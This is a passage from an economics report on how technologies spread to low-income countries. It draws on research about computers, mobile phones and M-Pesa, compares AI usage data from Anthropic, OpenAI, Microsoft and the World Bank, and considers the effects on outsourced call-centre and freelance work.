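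The method works less well in the low-income countries this report is about. It gave plausible and precise adoption dates for only 836 of 1,278 combinations of country and technology, and some of the failures were in African countries where decolonisation or civil war had disrupted the usual curve. The estimated lags for recent technologies are also probably too short, because the data end in 2003 and a country was included only if it had more than ten years of data on a technology. A country that first connected to the internet in 1998, for example, was left out of the internet estimates. This bias cannot explain the whole trend towards shorter lags, because lags were already shrinking at almost the same rate for technologies invented before 1950.

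### Arrival converged, use diverged

The income gap between rich and poor countries widened even as arrival lags shrank, so arrival alone can't explain it. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) looked for the explanation in how intensively countries used technologies. They estimated arrival lags and intensity of use for 25 technologies in 139 countries and compared 17 "Western" countries, a group that includes Japan, with the rest. The table shows what the trends in their 2017 manuscript imply for a technology invented at the start of the period and one invented at the end.

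| | Invented in 1820 | Invented in 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption lag in Western countries | 37 years | 11 years |
| Adoption lag in other countries | 79 years | 14 years |
| Intensity of use in other countries, relative to Western ones | 55% | 24% |

The difference in lags fell from 42 years to about three, while relative intensity fell by more than half. The estimates account for the effect of income on demand for technology, so the fall in intensity does not simply reflect poorer countries buying less of everything. Comin and Mestieri still found this fall when they let demand rise more than proportionally with income, though the trend was slightly weaker.

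A gap in use caused by a late start can shrink over time, while one caused by low intensity of use can persist. If use grows in proportion to the years since adoption, a country that starts three years late has 40% of the leader's use in the leader's fifth year and 94% in the fiftieth. A country that starts at the same time as the leader but uses the technology at 24% of the leader's intensity is still at 24% fifty years later. This helps to reconcile the divergence with a more hopeful finding. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) found that within a typical technology, countries converged by about 4% a year, a rate that would halve a gap in 17 years. Gaps can shrink as latecomers gain experience, yet settle at a wider level for newer technologies than for older ones.

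Comin and Mestieri then put the estimated trends into a model of economic growth. Average income in the Western countries was 1.9 times that of the others in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, so the ratio grew by a factor of 3.9. In the model it grew by a factor of 2.95, about 75% of the actual increase. Differences in adoption lags produced half of the divergence in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth century, shrinking lags would have narrowed the income gap on their own, but the growing gap in intensity widened it by more. If relative intensity had stayed at its early level, the ratio of incomes in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

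The model's results resemble actual incomes even though its technology estimates were not adjusted to fit them, which counts in its favour. But the model assumes that technology drives income, so the resemblance does not rule out that something else, such as bad government, held back both.

Comin and Mestieri also do not explain why intensity diverged. They found no sign that newer technologies need more capital, and they point out that the quality of institutions has become more similar across countries. Missing power, records and skills could be the cause, but they did not test this. A technology's date of invention accounts for only 11% of the variation in intensity outside the West. For example, the average country uses cars at 27% of the Western level and mail at 73%, though the two were invented only 45 years apart.

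Fink and colleagues, at the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the data to 31 technologies and reported that the divergence has reversed for those invented after 1990. They estimate that developing economies use 4G mobile networks at 135% of the intensity of advanced ones. However, the only post-1990 technologies in their data are 2G, 3G and 4G, which they measure by the number of people within reach of a network, whether or not those people have a phone. As an earlier section showed, most people who are offline already have coverage, so the reversal is evidence about coverage rather than use. For technologies that the study measures by use, the old pattern remains, with average intensity at 50% of the advanced level for personal computers and 44% for the internet.

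### Which countries bought computers?

Computers are the closest earlier parallel to AI in the office. *Cross-Country Technology Diffusion* (Caselli and Coleman, 2001) uses trade records to track the spread of computers between 1970 and 1990. Few countries had a computer industry, so imports were a good measure of how much computer equipment most countries installed. In 1990 the median country imported about $5 of this equipment per worker, while the average across countries was $60.

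Education was one of the strongest predictors of computer investment. Where the share of workers with more than primary schooling was one percentage point higher, computer investment per worker was about 1% higher. Among countries that exported no computers, where imports are the most reliable measure of that investment, the difference was as large as 5%.

Trade also mattered, but only manufactured imports from rich countries were reliably linked to investment in computers. Countries that imported 10% more of these goods per worker invested about 6% more in computers. Computers made up far too small a share of these imports to explain the link. Caselli and Coleman suggest that contact with foreign products and the people who sell them taught buyers what computers could do.

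Computer investment was also higher where overall investment was high and agriculture was a small part of the economy. Secure property rights predicted more computers in only some versions of the analysis. The share of people who spoke English made no difference once the other factors were included. The language result may not hold for AI, since a chatbot's usefulness depends much more directly on language than a payroll computer's did.

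In some versions of the analysis, sub-Saharan African countries bought more computers than their schooling, trade and other characteristics predicted. They still bought few, but there was no sign of an obstacle specific to the region beyond those the study measured.

### Why comparing countries cannot isolate one constraint

Caselli and Coleman's main results come from comparing countries in the same region. When they compared each country only with itself over time, almost none of the factors had a statistically significant effect. Schooling changes slowly, so twenty years may have been too short for its effect to show. Or countries with good schools may have bought computers because of some other lasting difference, such as more reliable courts. The data are consistent with both explanations, so they don't establish that a government could bring in more computers, or more AI, by improving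 its schools.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries rank in nearly the same order for one technology as for another. Their paper *World Technology Usage Lags* compared the use of ten technologies in 185 countries with past American use, and found that countries far behind in technology were usually about as far behind in income. Almost anything that separates rich countries from poor ones will therefore predict the use of almost any technology.

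Suppose that ten countries have an average of 12 years of schooling and an income of $40,000 per person, with 90% of people online and half of firms using business software. Ten others have 5 years of schooling and an income of $1,000, with 30% of people online and 5% of firms using the software. Schooling, income and internet access each predict software use perfectly here, so no statistical method can show which of them matters. Separating their effects would require an exception, such as a country with good schools but few internet connections. Real exceptions are rare, however, and often unusual in other ways. If this country had just come out of a civil war, the war could also explain its low software use.

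Controlling for income doesn't solve this, because income partly results from schooling and technology. The choice of control can also change the result. In the research on workers' tasks discussed earlier, computer use accounted for much less of the difference between countries when an index of schooling and health replaced income per person as the control.

Standard regressions can also mislead when factors are complements. If software needs both steady power and digital records, a country that fixes only its power supply gains nothing. But a standard regression estimates a separate effect for each factor, so it would attribute to power part of the difference between countries that have both and countries that have neither. An earlier working paper by Comin and Hobijn, on 19 technologies in 21 countries, also linked long adoption lags to low schooling and little trade. Its findings agree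 with Caselli and Coleman's, but they are weak confirmation because the paper compares countries in a similar way.

Studies of a change in one condition, such as the arrival of a submarine cable or a shortage of hydroelectric power, avoid much of this problem. Their weakness is that they measure the effect of that change only in places where the other conditions stay the same.

### Phones without wires, accounts without branches

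Mobile phones are the best example of how poor countries can skip a stage of development. They spread across sub-Saharan Africa even though few people there ever had a landline. A landline needs a wire to each building, and usually a customer who can be trusted to pay a monthly bill, whereas one mast can serve thousands of mobile phones and customers can buy airtime in advance. The phone companies still needed radio licences, electricity for the masts, and shops to sell airtime.

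Mobile money went further by using those phones to replace part of the banking system. Customers hand cash to an agent, often a shopkeeper, and receive the same amount as electronic money, which they can send to another phone. The recipient can then exchange it for cash at another agent. Aron (2017) describes this as "leapfrogging" formal banks, because it avoided the high cost of conventional banking where institutions were weak.

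The phone company Safaricom launched M-Pesa, the most famous mobile money service, in Kenya in 2007. By 2011 it was processing more transactions within Kenya than Western Union was worldwide, according to *Innovations in emerging markets*. PEDL's *Mobile Money* reports that the share of adults with a mobile money account across sub-Saharan Africa rose from 12% in 2014 to 33% in 2021.

M-Pesa didn't need bank branches, but it still relied on banks. VoxDev's *Mobile Money* explains that the phone company keeps customers' funds in a trust account at a commercial bank. M-Pesa also needed agents to handle cash, and they eventually came within reach of more than 90% of Kenyan adults. Suppose a village agent starts the day with $150 in cash. If workers in Nairobi send money home and ten relatives each withdraw $15, the agent runs out and has to close the service or travel to a town for more. Keeping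 agents supplied with cash across thousands of villages makes the network expensive to run.

Mobile money also needed permission from regulators, because banking law in many countries made no provision for a phone company that held the public's money. *Mobile Money Regulation* (2011) describes how regulators let companies other than banks issue electronic money and scaled identity checks to the risk, so that someone sending small sums did not need the documents a bank would require.

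M-Pesa itself took some experimentation. According to VoxDev, it began in October 2005 as a pilot with customers of microfinance lenders, supported by a British government grant. After listening to those customers, the team redesigned it as a way to send money to friends and family.

Other countries had phones but failed to repeat Kenya's success with mobile money. Evans and Pirchio (2015), in *An Empirical Examination of Why Mobile Money Schemes Ignite*, studied 22 countries and found rapid growth in only eight. They tried to choose roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, so the overall success rate may have been even lower. EPAR's *Mobile Money Regulations and Interoperability* (2015) reports that Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda had about as many registered users as adults. In Bangladesh, Pakistan and the Philippines, registered users made up less than 15% of adults at least six years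 after launch.

Some of these slow starters later recovered. PEDL lists Bangladesh and the Philippines among the countries where mobile money has spread rapidly. Failure in the first six years was therefore not permanent, and conclusions based only on data up to 2015 would have been too pessimistic about these two countries.

However, mobile money is also used much less regularly than the number of accounts suggests. GSMA's *The State of the Industry Report 2026* (2026) counts 2.3 billion registered accounts, but customers used only 593 million of them, about a quarter, in a given 30-day period. Some of the unused accounts belong to people who have several, and others to people who need to send money only a few times a year.

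### Is AI more like a phone or an office computer?

The table compares the two earlier cases with two of the AI tools discussed in the section on electricity and internet access.

| | What users can skip | What they still need |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone | A wire to each building, a monthly bill | A handset, a way to charge it, a powered mast nearby |
| Mobile money | A bank branch, a bank account | A phone, an agent with cash, rules that let phone companies hold funds |
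| Chatbot on a phone | A powerful computer, specialised software | A smartphone, data, a language the model handles well |
| Office agent | Some of the typing and technical set-up | Digital records, access to the firm's systems, staff who change how they work |

Like mobile money, a chatbot reaches people through equipment they already own, so its adoption lag can be only weeks. Fink and colleagues report that the United States produced more than 70% of the world's traffic to generative AI tools at launch but only about 25% a month later. By mid-2023, ChatGPT alone had about 500 million users a month. Use therefore spread abroad quickly, but perhaps not evenly, since most of the traffic outside the United States could have come from other rich countries or from India.

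AI resembles mobile money less when it is used inside firms. Safaricom could design one service for all of its customers because sending $20 is the same task in every village, whereas checking stock is different in every warehouse. Mobile money also created its own records from the first payment, so nobody had to type in an old ledger. An office agent has to work with whatever records a wholesaler already keeps, or the staff have to start keeping new ones. In this respect, office agents are closer to the computers of the 1980s, which arrived in most countries but did much more work in some than in others.

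Optimists can argue that AI might supply some of its own missing complements. Mobile phones needed masts that they could not provide themselves, but an AI system can read a photographed ledger, write the software that connects two programs, and explain both to the owner in everyday language. If earlier technologies were used less intensively because programmers and trained clerks were scarce, AI could ease that constraint. The provider also updates the model centrally, so a shop in Bujumbura gets the new version on the same day as one in Boston, without replacing a machine. The mobile money figures also show that use can nearly triple in seven years once agents, rules and customers are in place.

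The pessimistic reading is that fast arrival may not lead to equal use. Lags in arrival had been shrinking for two centuries before chatbots appeared, yet the gap in use widened. Phones and mobile money succeeded as services that individuals could adopt alone, while the firm surveys discussed earlier found that businesses often had digital payments and bookkeeping apps without relying on them. Leading countries will also keep increasing their use. If firms in a poor country raise the share of office work they do with AI from 2% to 10%, while firms in a rich one go from 10% to 60%, the poor country uses AI much more than before, but its intensity of use relative to the rich country falls from 20% to 17%.

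The gap is more likely to be short for a person using AI on a phone than for a firm with three warehouses. It is hardest to predict whether AI can replace the effort of reorganising work, because no technology in the historical data could do anything like it. AI largely solves the technical problem of reading a ledger, but the owner still has to get the storekeeper to record every bag of cement that leaves the warehouse, including those that leave without payment. Two centuries of data on technology use give little reason to expect owners to make such changes faster.

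## Does the use of AI follow these limits?

Current data on AI use partly support this contrast between a person with a phone and a firm with three warehouses. People and firms in poorer countries use AI less, and among firms the gap is widest for AI that runs inside their own systems. However, most of the data come from companies that sell AI, and each counts something different.

### Conversations, messages, people and firms

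An Anthropic index divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of working-age people, so a country with 2% of the people and 1% of the use scores 0.5. Anthropic introduced the index in September 2025 with data on more than 150 countries. The index counts conversations in Claude.ai, the chat product, so a programmer who has 50 conversations a week counts as much as 50 people who have one each. It leaves out programs that businesses build on Claude.

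OpenAI ranks 144 countries by ChatGPT messages per person. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals manage, so it excludes company accounts and the programming tool Codex. OpenAI acknowledges that the data probably understates business and technical use.

Microsoft estimates how many people aged 15 to 64 have used generative AI at least once in a given period, so someone who asked one question in six months counts as much as someone who uses AI all day. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), Microsoft starts from anonymised data from its own platforms and scales them up to each country's population. The scaling probably involves the most guesswork in poor countries, where many people go online only by phone.

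For the *World Development Report 2026*, the World Bank surveyed 3,813 formal firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, and 392 in the United States. All had at least five workers, and none were farms. The survey includes no low-income country. It also misses most workers in the poorer countries it covers, since almost 90% of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries are in businesses with fewer than ten people.

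| Source | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude.ai conversations, relative to working-age population | Claude inside businesses' own programs |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT messages per person | Company accounts and the programming tool |
| Microsoft | People who have used generative AI | How often they use it, and for what |
| World Bank | Formal firms that use AI | Very small businesses, farms, low-income countries |

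### How closely use follows income

In the first quarter of 2026, 17.8% of the world's working-age people used AI, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) puts the figure at 27.5% in the Global North, roughly the richer countries, and 15.4% in the Global South.

The gap is much larger for Claude. In September 2025, Singapore's use was 4.6 times what would be expected from its working-age population, while Indonesia's was 0.36 times, India's 0.27 and Nigeria's 0.2. Singapore therefore used Claude 23 times as much per working-age person as Nigeria.

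In the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) concluded that income per person explains these differences well. Where income was 1% higher, Claude use per person was about 0.7% higher, so a country with ten times the income would have about five times the use. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, used the same data to show that the relationship fails among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. Both findings can be right, because a line through all countries fits well if the poorest use Claude very little and the richest use it a lot, even if income explains almost none of the difference in use among middle-income countries.

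The companies also disagree about whether poorer countries are catching up. OpenAI reports that they are. The number of weekly ChatGPT users has grown fastest in Africa and Asia since July 2023, according to Search Engine Journal. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose furthest in the ranking of messages per person in the second quarter of 2026. But Microsoft found a widening gap between North and South, and Anthropic (2026) reported in the March edition of its index that the top 20 countries' share of Claude use, adjusted for population, had risen from 45% to 48%.

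Much of this disagreement could come from the choice of measure. Suppose use rises from 1% to 8% of people in a poor country and from 10% to 40% in a rich one. Use has grown eightfold in the poor country and fourfold in the rich one, but the gap has widened from 9 percentage points to 32. A country's rise in the rankings shows even less, because rankings give only the order of countries.

Within six months of ChatGPT's launch, middle-income countries accounted for half of the traffic to it that World Bank researchers recorded, which was less than their share of the world's population, about three-quarters. The World Bank presents this early spread as a break with history. It estimates that the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. The traffic figure for middle-income countries does not show how much people in low-income countries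 such as Burundi used ChatGPT.

### Countries that depart from the pattern

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) leads Microsoft's ranking, with 70.1% of working-age people using AI. The United States is 21st with 31.3%, although its average income is higher. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes the lead of countries such as the UAE, Singapore and Norway to early investment in digital infrastructure, AI skills and government use. This explanation is plausible for the UAE but says little about why use is lower in the United States, which has good infrastructure and produces many of the leading models.

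South Africa also has more AI users than its income would suggest. It ranks 46th of 147 economies in Microsoft's data, according to IT-Online. Its share of users, 23.1%, is well above the world average, although its income per person is about half the world average. Widespread use of English in business may help, since Fan and Nguyen found that AI use is lower where English is not an official language. But English is also Nigeria's official language, and Nigeria ranked low on Anthropic's index.

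Microsoft attributes a recent rise in AI use in Asia partly to better performance in Asian languages. OpenAI's data loosely fit this explanation. In June 2026, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest increases in active ChatGPT users among the languages OpenAI compared. But all three probably started from a low base, and the increases don't show that better performance in these languages attracted the users. A stronger test would compare user growth in languages where a new model improved a lot with user growth in similar languages where it barely improved.

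A country's rank in AI use also depends on which product is measured. *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Australia has the highest Claude use per person, with a share of use more than six times its share of population. Programmers and office workers may favour one chatbot and students another, so a country can rank high for Claude because of the kind of work people do there.

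### Firms use chatbots before agents

The World Bank's survey separates firms that use chatbots from those that use AI agents or automate a workflow with AI. The second group's use of AI is closer to the office agent discussed earlier.

| Share of firms | United States | Six developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, 5–19 workers | 24% | 17% |
| Chatbot, 20 or more workers | 51% | 27% |
| Agents or automated workflows, 5–19 workers | 14% | 8% |
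| Agents or automated workflows, 20 or more workers | 42% | 14% |

Small firms in the United States and the developing countries differ only modestly in chatbot use, but larger American firms are three times as likely as larger firms in the developing countries to use agents or automated workflows. Although larger firms in poor countries have more computers and better internet connections than small ones, even Malawian firms with 30 computers did their office work at roughly the level of a spreadsheet, which is too basic for an agent. The American sample is small, so the figures for larger firms are imprecise, but a threefold gap is too wide to be mostly noise.

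Firms need much less to use chatbots. In Nigeria, 21% of firms that keep their records mainly by hand already use some form of AI, mostly chatbots on phones. These firms could ask a chatbot to draft a letter to a supplier or suggest an idea for an advertisement without digitizing anything.

Higher American wages could also produce this pattern, and the survey cannot separate the effect of low wages from that of missing software. But the World Bank finds that differences in the mix of jobs explain only part of the lag in AI adoption, so firms in poorer countries use less AI than fixed exposure scores would predict. We would expect this if local conditions limit the use of AI, though the finding doesn't show which conditions matter.

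Counting the firms that use AI can also make the gap between countries look smaller than it is, because a firm counts as an adopter whether one employee or the whole office uses it. The World Bank's *South Asia Economic Update, October 2026* (2026) reports that 23.4% of formal firms in India use AI, compared with 42.7% in the United States. The gap is wider when the World Bank accounts for how advanced the use is.

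Another survey gives much higher figures. The World Bank's *How AI travels* reports that about half of the surveyed firms in Latin America and in the emerging economies of Europe and Central Asia have integrated AI into their business. Adoption was lowest in sub-Saharan Africa and the Middle East. The surveyed firms have links to the International Finance Corporation (IFC) and are probably larger and better financed than most. The survey also ranks East Asia lower than other surveys do, perhaps because few of the firms were in the region's digital hubs.

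Some uses of AI in poor countries may not appear in any of these figures. If a Kenyan bank built a customer-service program on Claude, its customers' questions would not raise Kenya's score in Anthropic's index. The same is true of Ask Viamo Anything, a service that lets people phone a local number from a basic handset, ask a question aloud and hear an answer from an AI model. It was designed for people without internet access, so Microsoft's count of people who use AI websites and apps would probably miss them too. In data from Botswana, Pakistan and Zambia, new callers typically had one exchange with the service, while those who had called five to ten times had about five.

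### Do people in poorer countries delegate more?

Work is the most common use of Claude overall, but coursework makes up its largest share of use in the countries with the lowest incomes, and personal use makes up its largest share in rich ones. A rise in Claude use in a poor country may therefore have little to do with its workplaces.

The work people in poorer countries do with Claude can be unusually complex. Anthropic attributes this to early adopters, who often have technical jobs and still dominate there, while many people in rich countries now use Claude for recipes or sports results. For example, a country with 100 users, all programmers, would appear to use AI in a more advanced way than one with 10,000 users from every occupation.

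People in lower-income countries also hand over whole tasks to Claude more often, even after Anthropic (2026) adjusts for differences in the tasks. In the June edition of its index, Anthropic classifies a conversation as automated in this way if the user gives an instruction with little further input, such as a request to translate a document, or only asks for changes to the result. In Australia, users stay more involved in 54.5% of conversations.

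Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 users on how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own. The answers were about 10 percentage points lower in high-income countries. This seems to conflict with the exposure estimates, which are higher for rich countries. Anthropic suggests that AI may be able to replace a larger share of the tasks that workers in poorer countries do each day.

But the two kinds of estimate describe different people. About 30% of those surveyed had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. A Claude user in Nairobi is likely to have a computer job, so the survey provides almost no information about Kenyan farmers or market traders. AI may be able to do a larger share of a Kenyan programmer's work than of an American programmer's, and still a smaller share of all work in Kenya than in the United States.

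More delegation could also have other causes. A shop owner without an accountant may have to accept finished accounts because nobody in the shop knows enough to improve a draft. Newer users also delegate more than people who have used Claude for at least six months, so a country with many recent users would tend to have more automated conversations. Neither explanation implies that employers need fewer people. A user who asks Claude to write an entire business plan may never have been able to pay anyone to write one.

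### Low use has many possible causes

A country's figure for AI use can be low because of how AI companies operate, whatever the conditions in its workplaces. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its chatbot in China, for example, and OpenAI's rankings exclude countries where it does not operate. Microsoft's figures are particularly uncertain for Russia, Iran and parts of China. People in a blocked country can sometimes connect through a server abroad, which adds their use to another country's total. Someone who uses only DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, appears in neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's data.

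Where AI services are available, low use can have many different causes. Suppose that 2% of office workers use AI in each of three countries. In the first, the power fails every afternoon. In the second, offices have power but keep their records on paper. In the third, offices have power and digital records, but a $20 monthly subscription costs a clerk on $1.20 an hour almost 17 hours' pay. Better electricity would help only in the first country, but the usage figure would be the same in all three. Claude use also matches the Atlas's task ratings only weakly, so it is not much help in checking which tasks local conditions rule out.

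Surveys that cover both AI use and business conditions can help identify which limits matter. The World Bank found that firms were more likely to use AI if they were more productive, had better access to markets and had innovated before. These traits tend to occur together, as they did with earlier technologies. For South Asia, the World Bank lists unreliable electricity, slow broadband and gaps in adult literacy as obstacles. Yet the region's electricity grid is now more reliable than the average for developing economies, while its broadband is slower than average. Broadband is therefore a more plausible explanation than electricity for any lag behind other developing economies, though this evidence doesn't prove it.

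Studies that change one condition are more informative. In one study, telling start-ups in an accelerator programme in middle- and high-income countries about other firms' successful uses of AI raised adoption by 44% and almost doubled revenue. A Czech programme that combined training, contact with other firms and exposure to several AI tools raised adoption by 26%. Many of these firms presumably already had electricity and computers and lacked only a good idea of what to do with AI. Such a programme might achieve much less for a business without digital records.

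### When the customer is abroad

Local obstacles to AI do little to protect call-centre staff, data workers and freelance writers who serve foreign clients, because those clients can replace them with software that runs elsewhere.

Suppose an American bank receives two million customer queries a year. Staff in Ohio answer half of them at $5 each, and a call centre in Manila answers the rest at $1.50 each. Software that could answer them all costs $500,000 a year plus $0.60 per query. The savings in Ohio alone would cover the fixed cost almost nine times over, so the bank would also gain from automating the Manila queries as long as they cost more than $0.60 each. A shop in Manila that pays local staff $0.50 per query would lose money on the same software. In this example, the savings on American wages cover the fixed cost of software that also replaces the call centre workers in Manila, so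 low Philippine wages protect only workers who serve local customers.

Weak infrastructure can even speed up automation in these jobs. When a power cut stops work at a call centre, software in a data centre elsewhere keeps running, which gives a foreign client another reason to use it. In a local office, a power cut stops the office's software as well as its staff.

The outcome matters a great deal to the Philippines, where outsourced business services employ about 1.3 million people. The best evidence on how AI changes this work comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025), the study behind the 15% gain among support agents mentioned earlier. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions by chat, mainly from small American businesses. An assistant built on GPT-3, a model from 2020, suggested replies that the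 agents could edit or ignore. The company introduced it gradually, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare agents who had it with those still waiting.

Agents who had two months' experience and used the AI assistant did about as well as agents who had more than six months' experience and worked without it. The most skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their work fell slightly. The assistant also made agents' English more fluent, especially outside the United States. During outages, agents who had used the assistant still performed better than before they had it, which suggests they had learned from its suggestions.

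These results show that AI can work well in a lower-middle-income country when a foreign client supplies the systems and the records, but they do not measure the effect on jobs. A 15% gain would let 870 agents do the work of 1,000 if the number of queries stayed the same, but the company would still need all 1,000 if lower costs brought in 15% more queries. Better English could also lead foreign companies to move more work to the Philippines. However, the assistant in the study always left the reply to a person, while newer systems can handle many conversations without one.

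Evidence from freelance work is less encouraging. In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu compared job posts on an online freelancing platform before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Within eight months, posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21% relative to posts for work that was harder to automate. Job posts directly measure what clients want, regardless of where freelancers live. But they are an imperfect measure of freelancers' total income, because a client who stops posting small writing jobs may still hire someone for a larger one.

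Weak national readiness for AI did not keep it out of South Asian firms that served foreign clients. *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?*, a World Bank presentation (2026), reports that the region scores below the average for developing economies on five dimensions of AI readiness, including infrastructure and skills. It also reports that outsourcing firms there adopted AI rapidly while their exports surged, but that younger workers with upper-middle levels of skill lost jobs. More broadly, AI made experienced workers more productive and reduced entry-level hiring.

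Since ChatGPT's launch, South Asian firms' links with American customers have also grown faster in sectors more exposed to AI. The World Bank interprets this as a sign of new export opportunities, but the data cover business relationships rather than employment. An outsourcing firm could gain clients and still employ fewer people if AI lets each employee serve more of them.

There is less evidence on data work. People who label images or check text for AI companies are usually paid for each item, and every item is already digital. A client can have a model label the easy images and pay people to label only the difficult ones. The growth of AI also creates more material to label, at least for now, but the new work may require a doctor or a programmer, while earlier work required only the ability to recognise things like traffic lights.
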